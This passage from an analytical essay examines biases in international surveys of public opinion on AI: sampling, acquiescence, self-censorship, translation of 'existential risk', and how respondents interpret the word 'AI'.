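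The two surveys give a rough idea of how large the bias might be. In the World Values Survey, 66% of people with an opinion in the four-country group called AI good for humanity, compared with 57% in the ten countries mostly in Africa and Latin America and 61% in the ten mostly rich ones. The range is only 9 points, and it depends on leaving out people who hadn't heard of AI. If we count them as not favorable, the shares fall to about 54%, 50% and 57%, and the mostly rich group has the highest share.

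The 2025 Ipsos online survey also included four countries from the second group (Colombia, Malaysia, Peru and South Africa) and six from the mostly rich group (Canada, Japan, Singapore, Sweden, Thailand and the United States). An average of 65% in the four and 54% in the six said AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The second group was 11 points more favorable than the mostly rich group in the online survey but 4 points less favorable in the national samples, a swing of 15 points.

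Sampling can't explain all of the 15-point swing, because the sets of countries only partly overlap and the questions were different. Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a statement about products, while the World Values Survey asked about humanity and had people choose between good and bad. Still, the swing is large compared with most of the differences that the five explanations are meant to account for.

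### The habit of agreeing

Acquiescence raises the figures for both excitement and nervousness in countries where it is common. The effect may be strong in India. In the 2025 survey, between 65% and 67% of Indians agreed with each of ten statements about AI, and between 23% and 26% disagreed. The statements covered, among other topics, whether AI made respondents excited or nervous, whether they understood it, whether they trusted their government to regulate it, and whether companies should have to disclose their use of it. American agreement ranged from 31% on trusting the government to 79% on disclosure.

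Indian respondents' totals were almost the same for ten very different statements, which would be unlikely if people had weighed each one. Many probably gave the same answer throughout, most of them "agree" and a minority "disagree". The 2025 figures therefore can't show whether Indians really felt both emotions strongly.

The 2026 figures are harder to dismiss. Suppose that a share *h* of respondents agrees with everything, and that among the rest a share *E* is excited and a share *N* is nervous. The survey will then find

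excited = *h* + (1 − *h*)*E*

nervous = *h* + (1 − *h*)*N*

and the gap between them will be (1 − *h*)(*E* − *N*). The habit adds people to both totals, but it can only shrink the gap, never create or reverse it. In India excitement was 16 points ahead in 2026, and acquiescence can't be the reason.

A steady habit of agreeing doesn't easily explain the changes over time either. Nervousness in India rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement barely changed. The following year, excitement rose by 14 points and nervousness fell by 2. A steady habit would not change one answer much more than the other, although a change in the sample might.

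Nor can acquiescence account for the widest differences between countries. In Indonesia only 43% agreed that AI made them nervous in 2025, so at most 43% can have been agreeing with everything. Even if all of them were, the share excited among the rest would be

(80 − 43) / (100 − 43) = 65%

compared with 38% of all Americans. Indonesians do agree with a lot of favorable statements about AI, but they don't agree nearly as often with an unfavorable one.

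### Self-censorship and translation

People may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes, which would make authoritarian countries look more positive about AI than they are. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) provides the nearest evidence. It used national surveys from 47 countries and concluded that differences in democracy partly explain why acceptance of AI is higher in emerging countries. Self-censorship is one possible reason, but people under authoritarian governments may also see more favorable news about AI and believe it. The analysis can't show whether respondents were hiding doubts.

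List experiments can measure self-censorship more directly. Researchers show people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. Half the people get a list that also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) used this method in China and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points.

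No one appears to have done the same for AI, which is surely less dangerous to discuss than the regime. If we take 25 points as an upper limit, China's excitement figure for 2026 would fall from 83% to 58%, still far above the American 33%. Chinese respondents also voice some worries quite freely, since they reported their growing fear of AI's harms in a state academy's surveys. And self-censorship explains little of the enthusiasm in democracies such as South Korea.

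Translation could bias the results in either direction. Gittings (2025), in *Existential Risk*, notes that the usual Chinese term for "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian*, appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. Respondents who had never seen the term might give blank or cautious answers, and a poll that used it would then understate their fear. A different translation could overstate it. The English version of a 2023 Chinese government document contains the phrase "existential issue", but the Chinese adjective, *xianshi*, is closer to "actual" or "realistic". If a poll used a similar word, people could agree that AI poses an "actual" risk without having extinction in mind. Pollsters can avoid much of this bias by asking in plain words about the end of the human race, as YouGov does.

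The size of these errors is unknown for questions about extinction. The World Values Survey shows that small differences in how a question is asked or its answers are counted can change the results a great deal. Flanders and Nungsari report that the survey recorded nobody in Morocco or Singapore as unaware of AI, possibly because of how interviewers there asked the question. Treating "don't know" answers differently changed the estimated share of people able to give an opinion by as much as 32 points.

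The word "AI" means different things to different people. Before surveying more than 140 countries in 2026, Gallup held long test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that participants generally took AI to mean chatbots, and that an abstract definition confused them more than it helped. People who have a chatbot in mind will probably find AI ending humanity far-fetched, which would lower measured fear in countries where that meaning is most common.

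The interviewers also asked whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future, and many refused to choose. One South African was proud of using ChatGPT as his company's fifteenth employee, but also said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about hope and worry. People who feel both can now say so, but people who tend to say yes to any question may also answer yes to both.
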